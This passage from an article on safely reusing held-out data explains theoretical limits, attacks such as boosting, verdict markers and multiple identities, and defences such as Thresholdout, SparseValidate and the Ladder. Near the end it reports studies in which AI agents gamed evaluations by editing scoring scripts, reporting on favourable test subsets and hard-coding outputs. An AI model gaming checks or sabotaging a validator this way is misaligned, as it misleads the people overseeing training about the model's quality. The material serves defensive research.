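The adversary chooses the values with a fingerprinting code, which computer scientists developed to trace pirated films and software. A distributor marks every customer's copy differently, so that even if several customers mix their copies to hide the marks, the mixed copy still identifies at least one of them. In the proof, the items in the sample correspond to the customers who mix their copies, and the mechanism's answers correspond to the mixed copy. The adversary keeps a running score of how well each item's values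 match the answers. When an item's score is high enough, the adversary concludes that the item is in the sample and leaves it out of later queries. The adversary eventually identifies the whole sample, which leaves the mechanism with nothing to base its answers on.

A rough calculation shows why this takes about n² queries. One item among n shifts each answer by about 1/n, so its influence over k queries adds up to about k/n. Random matches add up to about √k, so the item's influence stands out from chance once k is larger than about n².

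This adversary designed the distribution and knows its secrets, whereas a validator's photographs contain no encryption keys. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) answers part of this objection. It separates the party that chooses the distribution from the party that asks the queries and lets no information pass between them. The n² limit still holds, under the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. Each item in the construction also contains a public key, which the adversary learns through its first queries. The adversary can then encrypt values for every item, while the mechanism can decrypt only those for items in its sample.

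The distribution in this version is still artificial. The theorems rule out a general guarantee beyond n² queries, but they don't show that a held-out set of ordinary photographs would fail at that point. The limit also disappears when the number of possible records is small compared with n, because the sample then resembles the whole distribution. The Ladder avoids the limit by answering a narrower question. It reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far.

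In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) prove that mechanisms which add noise can answer only about n adaptive queries from n correlated examples, compared with about n² when the examples are independent. Their result covers queries whose sample averages would be reliable if the adversary had fixed them in advance. It matters for benchmarks with several questions about one passage, since those examples are correlated.

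### Whether the validator needs randomness

*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mechanism without random noise cannot do as well as one with noise against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Such an adversary can force any deterministic mechanism into an error of more than ten points after about n log n queries.

The attack works by elimination, starting from a list of every dataset the mechanism might hold. Because the mechanism is deterministic, the adversary can calculate the answer each dataset would produce. It then searches for a query for which many datasets would produce answers above 0.5 and many would produce answers below it. The search starts from a query whose true answer is near 0 and changes the query's value on one data point at a time until the true answer is 1. If the mechanism's answer depends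 only on the query's values on its own examples, each change affects only the datasets that contain that point, so the answers cannot all cross 0.5 at once. At some step, the query must therefore split the list, and the mechanism's real answer then eliminates at least a tenth of it.

Cohen and colleagues used ChatGPT to help extend the proof to all deterministic mechanisms. For 10,000 examples, their construction takes about 1.2 million rounds, so the attack does not threaten a process of 1,000 rounds. The attack also requires a list of more datasets than any computer could store.

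A deterministic mechanism can again answer about n² queries if the adversary has realistic computing power. It extracts a few random bits from its own sample and expands them with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. A validator can therefore use an ordinary pseudorandom generator for its noise, provided the seed stays secret. An adversary that knows the seed can subtract the noise and recover the exact average. If the adversary has unlimited computing power, a mechanism with b private random bits fails after about n log n + b queries, so it needs about n² truly random bits to answer n² queries.

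### One bit is enough

The elimination and boosting attacks both work without exact scores. The first uses only whether an answer is above 0.5, and the second only whether a guess scored above 50%. A validator that returns only "accept" or "reject" can reveal the same information if the adversary can place its guesses close to the acceptance threshold.

The placement matters because a verdict carries a full bit of information only when both outcomes are equally likely. If an update has a 1% chance of passing, the verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. In the example of the hidden loss, the validator would reject all 49 trial updates, and the adversary would learn almost nothing from the verdicts alone. It would do better to choose a region half as large, so that the expected loss is 50 mistakes and each update has about an even chance of passing. Each accepted update then changes the model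 and therefore the baseline for the next trial, but the adversary can see that change in the published model.

A thousand verdicts contain at most 1,000 bits, while 10,000 balanced binary labels contain 10,000. The adversary therefore cannot learn all the labels from the verdicts, but it can raise its reported accuracy without doing so. After 1,000 guesses in the boosting attack, it can predict any one label with only 57% confidence, which across all 10,000 labels raises the reported accuracy by seven points.

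Keeping the verdicts secret does not help much, since a source can infer them from the published model. The source can add a harmless marker to its update, such as an odd answer to one rare input, then give that input to the next published model and see whether the odd answer appears. Averaging many updates weakens the marker but may not erase it.

### Several identities, one transcript

A source's transcript is everything it has learned from the validator's answers so far. Cooperating sources can combine their transcripts, so a limit on submissions per identity does not limit what they learn together.

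Suppose a validator with 10,000 binary labels allows each identity 20 submissions. One identity using the boosting attack can inflate its reported accuracy by about one point. Fifty identities have 1,000 submissions between them and can inflate it by about seven points. The bias grows with the square root of the total number of submissions, regardless of how they are divided among identities.

The attack is also hard to spot from any single account. The random guesses can arrive in any order, or all at once, because none depends on another's score. Only the final vote is adaptive, and the adversary can submit it from a new identity with no history. Blum and Hardt note that a leaderboard which protects each team's score separately relies on nobody using several accounts, but the operator of an open network cannot assume this.

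When verdicts are public, as in the network that trained the 72-billion-parameter model, the adversary also learns from the verdicts on honest sources' updates. A validator in such a network therefore has to count its verdicts across all sources together rather than separately for each source.

### Held-out examples in the training data

Held-out examples can also reach a source without any queries by entering its training data, which researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised the examples works like the lookup table in the opening section.

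In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks in November 2026. A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions and tends to continue any text it receives. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers. One also reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted a test example as leaked only if the model reproduced the question, its options or context, and the reference answer in full.

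Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked example as wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

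This correction probably overstates the effect, since a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The matching rule understates it, because a model can benefit from examples it does not recite word for word. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model that sees one can write the other without having memorised it.

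Tests that developers keep out of the task description can leak too. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which hidden tests check agents' solutions to computing tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. The older Kimi K3 did so on one task.

Limiting the number of answers or adding noise to them does not prevent contamination, because the information does not leak through the answers. Public benchmarks are the most exposed, but a private held-out set can also leak if the validator sends its examples to outside labellers or to an AI judge run by another company. When the update is a batch of training data, a hostile source can include any held-out examples it has obtained.

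A partial leak is enough to mislead the validator in the running example. Suppose the current model is right 90% of the time and the adversary has 1,000 of the 10,000 held-out examples. An update that memorises those 1,000 examples can correct about 100 mistakes. If the update also lowers accuracy on everything else by one percentage point, it adds about 90 mistakes on the remaining 9,000 examples, so the validator would see a slight improvement.

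## Rules for reusing a held-out set safely

A validator can limit what its answers reveal about the held-out set in two ways. It can allow so few different sequences of answers that a union bound covers them all, or it can ensure that no single held-out example has much effect on any answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) develops both methods and gives a rule for reusing data based on each. Both assume that information about the held-out set reaches the sources only through the answers, so neither protects against contaminated training data.

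### Few possible transcripts

Suppose that a held-out set has a probability of at most β of misjudging any one update fixed in advance. If a source's transcript can take only N different values, the set misjudges the update that the source actually sends with a probability of at most N·β. Dwork and colleagues prove this with the same kind of count as the tree of possible submissions: each transcript leads to one update, so the source could send at most N. With Hoeffding's inequality for each update, the error bound is

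ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

The description length of the transcript is the number of bits needed to write it down, log₂ N. If the 1,000 accept/reject verdicts can form any pattern, we get the 19-point bound from the tree (18.7 before rounding), which is too loose to be much use for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

The bound is based on the total number of verdicts, so it holds no matter how clever the sources are or how many identities they use. Publishing the accepted model does not weaken the bound, because the updates and verdicts determine that model. To get below 18.7 points with the same data, the validator has to rule out most patterns of verdicts in advance, usually by stopping after a fixed number of rejections or acceptances.

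These figures apply to one model's error rate. As with fresh data, they double for a comparison of two models, and a bound that uses the variance can make them much smaller.

### Little influence for any one example

Differential privacy makes the second idea precise. Let M(S) be the answers that a randomised mechanism gives when it holds the dataset S. The mechanism is differentially private with parameter γ if

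Pr(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^γ · Pr(M(S′) ∈ O)

for every set of answers O and every pair of datasets S and S′ that differ in one record. A smaller γ means that each record has less influence. A weaker version of the definition adds a small constant to the right side.

Suppose a source builds an update from such answers. Replacing one of the validator's examples would barely change the probability that the source sends any given update. The update therefore cannot do much better on the held-out examples than on new ones. Dwork and colleagues show that if γ is at most ε for the whole series of answers, the update's measured loss is too low by ε or more with a probability of at most 3·exp(−ε²n). For n = 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.02, so γ can be at most 0.02.

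A source cannot make private answers less private by computing on them, so the validator does not need to know how the source uses them. The γ values of successive answers add up, but under the weaker definition the total grows only with about the square root of the number of answers. This is why noise raises the limit from about n queries to about n².

Limiting the length of answers doesn't guarantee differential privacy, since even a single bit can reveal a fact about one person's record, and differentially private answers can be very long. Dwork and colleagues connect the two rules through max-information, which measures how much a transcript can raise the probability of any particular dataset. Max-information adds up over rounds, so a validator can use both kinds of rule on one held-out set.

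### Splitting the data, or adding noise

The simplest rule is to split the held-out set and use each part once. If the validator in the example splits its set across 1,000 rounds, each round gets ten examples and the error bound is 73 points. But the validator needs a new part only when sources can act on what the old one revealed. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, count these occasions as rounds of adaptivity, each a batch of queries that do not depend on one another's answers. The boosting attack has only two such rounds, the random guesses and the final vote. If the validator scores the guesses on 5,000 examples and the vote on the other 5,000, all the scores are accurate to within 3.3 points.

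Liu and colleagues wrote a tool that calculates an upper limit on a data analysis's rounds of adaptivity from its code. In their experiments, splitting the data gave the lowest error for 400 independent queries followed by one query that used all their answers. Adding noise gave the lowest error for an analysis with 400 rounds of adaptivity.

A validator can limit how often an adversary adapts by delaying its answers. If it publishes verdicts and a new model only after every 100 submissions, an adversary has ten rounds in which to adapt over 1,000 submissions. One part of 53,000 examples for each round, or 530,000 in all, is then enough for one-point precision, while a fresh sample for each submission would take 53 million. But sources must work from an old model until the batch ends, and updates that passed separately may do harm when the validator combines them.

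The other simple rule is to answer every query from the whole set and add random noise. In the Gaussian mechanism, the noise follows a normal distribution. More noise hides the held-out examples better but makes each answer less accurate. Rogers and colleagues derive an explicit bound on the total error. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 queries and 95% confidence, the bound is 32 points at the best noise level. Lowering it to one point takes about 10.3 million examples, which is a fifth of what fresh data would require but far more than the 316,000 given by the formula without constants. By this bound, adding noise takes less data than using fresh samples only after about 70 queries.

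Some of the extra data that adaptive queries require is unavoidable. Rogers and colleagues attacked the Gaussian mechanism with 5,000 examples and up to 50,000 queries, and their bound on the root-mean-square error was never more than 2.5 times the error the attack caused. A different mechanism might still do better. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) calls it a central question whether about √k/ε + 1/ε² examples could be enough for k adaptive queries. For 1,000 queries answered to within one percentage point, that would be about 13,000 examples before constants, instead of 316,000.

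### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout rule is based on differential privacy. It uses a fixed budget and a second dataset that sources may study freely. It handles each submission as follows.

1. The validator computes the average loss on the open data and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between the two averages with a threshold that includes random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the average from the open data.
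4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average plus noise and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a source's updates do equally well on the open and held-out data, the source learns only that the two results match. The number of such updates that can be screened safely grows exponentially with n, but at most about n² updates can overfit the open data.

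To test the rule, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with random attributes and random labels. An analyst selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. With ordinary reuse, the classifier's measured accuracy on the held-out set was more than 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

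The proof requires much more data than the experiment used. For small budgets, the published constants give

n = 1,536 · B · ln(4m/δ) / τ²

where B is the budget, m the number of submissions and τ the tolerance. With a budget of one, 1,000 submissions and a ten-point tolerance, this is 1.73 million examples. Fresh samples for all 1,000 submissions would take only 530,000. Thresholdout has the advantage when submissions are far more numerous. For a million of them it needs 2.8 million examples, while fresh samples would take 875 million. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four points and less noise than the proof requires, so its success is evidence about one kind of analyst and does not guarantee safety against an adversary.

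The rule also works without open data, because the proof holds wherever the first estimate comes from. A source could state the loss it expects, and the validator would reveal information about the held-out set only if that estimate was badly wrong.

### SparseValidate

SparseValidate is the counterpart based on description length. The validator returns one bit for each submission and stops when it reaches a preset limit on either submissions or failures. If nearly all updates pass, a pass reveals little, and the transcript can be described by a short list of the rounds in which an update failed.

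Allowing at most ten rejections in 1,000 submissions reduces the number of possible patterns of acceptances and rejections from about 10³⁰¹ to about 2.7 × 10²³. For 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the error bound is then 5.4 percentage points for any one submission, or 5.6 for all of them at once. The test can be any yes-or-no function of the held-out set, so a validator could reject an update because it harms a particular group.

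*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) reverses the rule, so that failures use little of the budget and successes use it up. Its method is meant for scientists who test many false hypotheses to find a few true ones. It would be little help to the validator in the example, who expects to accept 950 updates.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants mostly need to know their best score so far. The Ladder stores the lowest loss it has published. If a submission's loss is lower by more than a step size η, the Ladder rounds the new loss to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it. Otherwise it publishes the stored loss again.

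Because losses lie between 0 and 1, the record can fall only about 1/η times, where η is the step size. The transcript is therefore a list of when the record fell and to what value, which takes at most about (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits for k submissions. A smaller step makes the published scores more precise but lets the record change more times. At the best step size, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

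For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, the count in Blum and Hardt's proof gives an error of about 16 points, with a step size between five and six points. Because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, halving it takes about eight times as much data. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can have an error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2). That limit is lower than the error they prove for their own rule, so a better rule or a better proof may be possible.

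Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, estimates that keeping the error within one point takes a million examples, more than most competitions have. That estimate leaves out constants and logarithms. With them included, Zheng's formula gives about 22 million examples for 1,000 submissions from one account. Zheng also notes that no known attack causes as much error as the bound allows, so the Ladder may work better than the formula suggests.

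The Ladder is weaker if entrants can open new accounts. When each account has its own record, the first submission from a new account always receives a score, so an attacker who opens an account for every submission gets as much information as it would without the Ladder. In a simulation of the boosting attack with 1,000 labels, Zheng raised the reported accuracy from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. Exact rankings also let an attacker with two accounts eventually learn every label. The attacker submits from the accounts in turn, changing one label at a time, and a rise in rank shows that the change was right.

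Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which works even if entrants have several accounts. Similarly, a validator with a single current model can keep one record for all sources, so a source gains nothing by taking a new identity.

Another attack needs only one account. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues submit a separate model for each input variable and note which submission last changed the record. They keep the variable from that submission, try adding each of the others to it, and repeat. Every variable they keep fits the held-out data a little by chance, and these small advantages add up.

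In a simulation with 1,000 meaningless variables and about 40 leaderboard examples, repeating the attack ten times lowered the published mean squared error to about 0.4. The expected error on new data was close to 1, no better than always predicting the average. Blum and Hardt's theorem gives no useful guarantee for so few examples, and the attacked version of the leaderboard published any improvement that passed a weak significance test. Stricter tests reduced the overfitting. A training process is exposed to the same attack because each update builds on the last accepted model.

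Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose adding noise by publishing an average over random resamples of the losses. Ten resamples gave enough noise to hide the changes of record, but 1,000 did not. An attacker can average out the noise by submitting the same model many times, so the organiser has to reject duplicates or limit the number of submissions.

### The one-bit ladder

Bertran and colleagues use their one-bit feedback to build a simpler version of the Ladder, which publishes no scores and stops after a fixed number of submissions or a fixed number of improvements on the best model so far. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the transcript up to the j-th improvement in T submissions can take at most C(T − 1, j − 1) forms, the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 submissions.

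With seven improvements in 1,000 submissions, this is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. If the validator has 10,000 examples and divides the 5% chance of error equally among the seven, the bound is 1.7 points for the first model and 4.5 points for the seventh. The number of submissions matters little. With 50 instead of 1,000, the bound for the seventh model would still be 3.3 points.

Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for error rates, which vary less by chance when they are far from 50%. If the seventh model's measured error rate is 10%, its true error rate lies between about 7.5% and 12.9%. The guarantee covers only models that set a new record. The validator must fix both limits before it starts, because choosing them after seeing the transcript invalidates the calculation.

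Another of their bounds restricts only the submission. A fresh agent that has never seen the held-out set rebuilds the model from a short written description, and the validator scores the rebuilt model. If descriptions have at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound for 10,000 examples is 13.8 points. It covers all possible descriptions at once, so the validator can score any number of submissions and report the scores at any precision. This could suit agents that improve training code, whose changes may fit into a sentence, but a gradient cannot be described so briefly.

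### Looser assumptions, tighter bounds

Most honest analysts overfit far less than the worst case allows. Rogers and colleagues exploit this with a method called Guess and Check, which uses part of the data to guess an answer with a margin of error and the rest to check the guess. If the guess passes, the analyst receives it unchanged. If it fails, the analyst receives a rounded answer from the checking data, and later checks become stricter to make up for the information released. The method needs no fixed budget, and in their experiments its margins were orders of magnitude better than the worst-case bounds. However, an adversary can make the guesses fail, and each failure reduces the precision available for later answers.

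Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, shows that a validator can avoid adding noise if each answer uses a random subsample and contains only a few bits, because the subsample's randomness is enough to limit overfitting. But subsampling makes the check less precise. If the validator in the example scored each update on a random 1,000 of its 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the measured change would rise from 0.14 to 0.45 points at 2% disagreement, which is too much for a tolerance of one point.

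A validator can also do better if it knows something about the data distribution. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives an efficient mechanism whose data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. It works when the validator can sample from a known distribution under which no record is much rarer than in the real one. Simulations and designed experiments can meet this condition because a known process generates their inputs, but a validator of street photographs usually has no such process. The data requirement also grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error, so cutting the error from ten percentage points to one takes about 10,000 times as much data.

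### Using up the budget on purpose

Researchers designed these rules for analysts who want true answers. Such analysts try not to overfit, so they rarely fail and a small budget of failures lasts. But a saboteur can fail deliberately to use up the budget.

The table gives the error bounds for 10,000 examples, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, with the kind of submission that uses up each budget.

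| Rule | Error bound | What uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | 32 points | no budget |
| Any pattern of verdicts | 18.7 points | no budget |
| Ladder, best step size | 16 points | no separate budget |
| SparseValidate, ten rejections | 5.4 points | bad updates |
| One-bit ladder, seven improvements | 4.5 points | slight improvements |
| Thresholdout, budget of one | needs 1.7 million examples for ten points | updates that fit only the open data |

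With SparseValidate, the adversary in the example could send ten ruined models in the first ten rounds. The validator would correctly reject them all, but doing so would use up its budget while the adversary still had 40 updates to send. The validator would then have to either keep using the same set without the 5.4-point guarantee or stop, in which case the adversary would have halted the training run.

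Chance can have the same effect. With the threshold at 25 additional mistakes, the validator would reject about 37 of the 950 harmless updates, more than three times the budget. Raising the threshold to 50 mistakes avoids this, but a budget large enough to reject 50 hostile updates weakens the bound to 10 points. The validator could instead replace the held-out set after every ten rejections. Fifty hostile updates would then use up five sets, or 1,000 examples per update, and would take the adversary almost no effort.

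Thresholdout has a similar weakness, since an adversary can easily train an update to fit only the open data. Nakkiran and Błasiok warn that frequent bad hypotheses would quickly make it unusable even without sabotage.

Successful submissions affect the one-bit ladder much more than failed ones. Bertran and colleagues' version has no margin, so one extra correct answer counts as an improvement. A random change to the best model will raise its score slightly about half the time, so a saboteur could use up seven improvements in about 14 submissions. The original Ladder prevents this by requiring each improvement to meet a minimum margin. If the current error rate is 10% and the margin is one percentage point, there can be at most ten improvements, and a saboteur would have to make the model better to use one up. But the margin would also reject most honest updates in a run that proceeds by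 small steps.

Giving each source its own rejection budget stops one identity from using up everyone else's, but the error bound still depends on the total number of rejections. Fifty identities with one permitted rejection each can cause 50 rejections, which gives the 10-point bound again. If an adversary can create identities without limit, the total has no limit either, and the bound returns to 18.7 points. Also capping total rejections restores the guarantee, but an adversary with enough identities can then use up the whole budget.

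Separate budgets therefore work only if identities cost something. The validator could require a deposit that a source loses when its update fails. In the example above, the deposit would have to cover the cost of 1,000 new labelled examples. Honest newcomers may not be able to afford that, and some would lose their deposits by chance.

Alternatively, the validator can use a held-out set large enough to cover every possible pattern of verdicts, so there is no budget to exhaust. Suppose it rejects any update that changes correctness on more than 2% of the data and sets the threshold at half a point. With a bound that uses the variance, about 1.2 million examples are enough to judge 1,000 adaptive updates, with at most a 5% chance of accepting any one-point loss or rejecting any harmless update. The same inequality requires 17,100 fresh examples a round, or 17 million in all. Each further verdict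 adds only about 1,200 examples to the reused set because it doubles the number of possible patterns, while each fresh sample must be large enough to keep the chance of error in its own round very small.

A saboteur can waste rounds under this rule by failing on purpose, but this does not weaken the guarantee. Reusing the set reduces the number of inputs needed, but may increase the number of labels. If the validator labels only the examples on which the two models disagree, fresh data would need about 340,000 labels. With the reused set, successive updates could change the answers to different examples until nearly all 1.2 million needed a label.

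## How much overfitting happens in practice, with people and with AI agents

The error bounds for a reused held-out set allow for the worst possible source. Two 2019 studies measured how much ordinary researchers overfit when they reuse test data, and both found far less overfitting than the bounds permit.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, and had often tuned their models directly on the test images. To find out how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took the images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and scored a decade's worth of models on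 both the old and the new images.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If overfitting had caused these drops, later models should have lost the most, because they had had more chances to adapt to the old test images, but on CIFAR-10 they lost the least. The best model there fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the deep learning era fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of improvement on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

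Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. For ImageNet, they recorded what share of labellers picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set when they used the images labellers picked most often, and 12 points lower when they matched the original's pick rates. Replacing a held-out set could shift a validator's scores by a similar amount, even if the validator follows the same written procedure. The validator therefore has to score the current model and the update on the same set, and never compare scores from different sets.

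This design can't rule out overfitting that inflated all the scores by the same amount over years of reuse, because that wouldn't change the trend across models. A cleaner test needs old and new data from a single random split.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle divides each competition's test data into a public part, which produces the scores entrants see as they work, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, most of which had thousands of submissions.

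The closest analysis covered 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most, the average gap between public and private accuracy was below two percentage points, and public accuracy was higher about as often as private accuracy. Five had larger gaps, but each had a very small test set or a split that was not truly random. One had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people.

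Overfitting should be worst among the leading entries, which have adapted the most. In the four largest competitions, the gap between public and private scores for the top tenth of submissions was at most about one point. One of these, a speech-recognition contest, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, yet its leading entries did slightly better on the private data. If the labels had been binary, the boosting attack could have combined that many random submissions into one with a reported accuracy of about 94%.

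Some mild overfitting probably occurred, since large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. But the results are much more reassuring than the Kaggle examples that Dwork and colleagues cited as a warning in 2015. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which is the number the validator in the running example has. However, unlike a saboteur, Kaggle's entrants had good reason to avoid overfitting, because the private data decided who won.

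### Why reuse did so little harm

Bertran and colleagues review several explanations. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that models from ordinary research make similar predictions, so chance can separate their scores only slightly. Two lists of random binary guesses on 10,000 examples disagree on about half of them, and chance typically separates their scores by about 71 mistakes. At the 2% disagreement in the running example, the typical gap is about 14 mistakes.

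Feldman and colleagues pointed to the number of classes. A wrong guess at a yes-or-no label reveals the right answer, but a wrong guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes rules out only one of them, so an attacker learns less from each score.

Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021 that successful methods have short descriptions. An expert can often rebuild a good model after hearing only its architecture, its optimiser and a few settings. Bertran and colleagues' bound for 32-token descriptions is based on the same idea.

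These explanations depend on how researchers normally behave. An adversary can instead submit models that disagree at random. It can also reduce 1,000 classes to two by choosing between the current model's two most likely answers for each image.

### Agents that edit training code

AI agents now do much of this tuning, and they run experiments far faster than people. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes autoresearch, a system that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits one file, which contains the training code for a small language model, and has a fixed time limit for each experiment. A single score measures how well the trained model predicts held-out text. The agent keeps each change that improves the score and undoes the rest.

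In two days, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments on a small model and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a larger model, they cut its training time by 11%. This is some evidence against overfitting, because changes that only suited the small model's validation data would probably not have helped a larger one. But the 20 changes were tested on the larger model only as a group, so some of them may have been useless.

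Other agents have had more trouble with overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle competitions. The agents tried many solutions and submitted the one with the best validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of this gap would exist without any overfitting, because picking the best of many test scores also rewards luck on the test set.

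Hambardzumyan and colleagues give two causes for the gap. The agents reported their own scores and sometimes gamed them, and the same validation data was used to guide the search and to choose the final submission. Their system, AIRA2, addresses both problems. It splits the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agents never see the labels in the last two parts, and a separate program computes every score.

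Without these changes, the system beat about 57% of the human entrants after 24 hours and had not improved after 72 hours. With them, it beat 72% after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours.

The system did almost as well when it chose its final submission using the data that had guided the search, so keeping separate data for that choice mattered little. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scoring, rather than memorised data, caused most of the earlier trouble. When agents made their own validation splits, a poor solution could win through a lucky split, and bugs in scoring code sometimes produced perfect scores on any data. An adversary could create such errors on purpose. A source that can choose the examples or run the scoring code could do so without learning anything about the held-out set.

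In a pilot study in *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) saw agents interfere with scoring more directly. They gave the agents the original code and data from published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the results. On 5 of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the test set, editing the scoring script or writing the final outputs into the code.

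In the main study, Zhong and colleagues blocked the agents' access to the test set, used a separate agent to score the results, and used an auditor agent to look for cheating. Auditors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, but the auditors flagged no runs in the main study. The best agent still improved on published results by an average of 10.4% on the unseen test data. Most of its gains came from familiar steps such as changing the learning rate or enlarging the model, which fits the idea that successful methods have short descriptions.

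### Passing the method to a fresh agent

Bertran and colleagues tested that idea directly. Their experiment would be hard to run with people, who can't forget what they have learned, but a new copy of an AI agent has no memory of an earlier run. It used three agents, all based on Claude Opus:

1. An explorer edits training code and sees only the validation score of each model it trains.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a compressor reads its notes and describes the method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens.
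3. A reproducer receives the prompt and the training data, but neither the validation data nor the explorer's code, and trains its own model.

Anything the explorer learned about the validation set can reach the reproducer's model only through the prompt. If that model scores as well as the explorer's, the method's success probably does not depend on details of the validation set.

The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying images, modelling text and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The explorer made up to several hundred attempts at each task. Its validation scores stayed close to its scores on a third dataset that no agent could see. The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 record-setting models. Their success rate was the same with 32 and 64 tokens. All three failures were in image classification.

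The prompts were often strings of abbreviations. One language model had about 30 non-standard settings, but a 16-token prompt was enough to match its performance. An 8-token prompt left out the batch size and some other settings, and performance fell sharply. Reproducers with an empty prompt did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later improvement came from the prompt.

A second experiment replaced the scores with one bit of feedback and allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on the unseen data by at most 1.9 points, within the one-bit ladder's guarantee.

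Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the explorer the validation examples and their labels, and told it that its only goal was to maximise the validation score. They also shrank the validation set for several tasks, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and added wrong labels for two tasks. The agents trained on the validation examples. Of 102 record-setting models, 38 scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on the unseen data.

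Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match any of those 38 models. They also failed to match 6 of the other 64, so the test caught every overfitted model and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest. With only 38 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%, or higher if models from the same run tend to pass or fail together.

The test is also too coarse for the validator in the example. It counts a reproducer with 86% accuracy as matching an explorer with 90%, but the validator wants to catch losses of one point. At the same rate of false alarms, it would wrongly flag about 89 of the 950 honest updates. Each test requires a new training run.

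### Good scores from invalid methods

A method can score well on new data from the same source and still be useless. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build models that predict which patients will die in hospital. The records included details that hospitals add after admission, such as the length of the stay and the procedures performed. These details raise the validation score, but a doctor who needs a prediction at admission doesn't have them yet.

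In September 2026, agents based on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra used such details in all ten of their runs when their only instruction was to maximise the score. When the researchers told them to predict at admission and use no later information, neither used the details in any of ten runs. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the details in both conditions. A simple program that adds whichever variable most improves the score made the same mistake, so the error does not require an intent to deceive.

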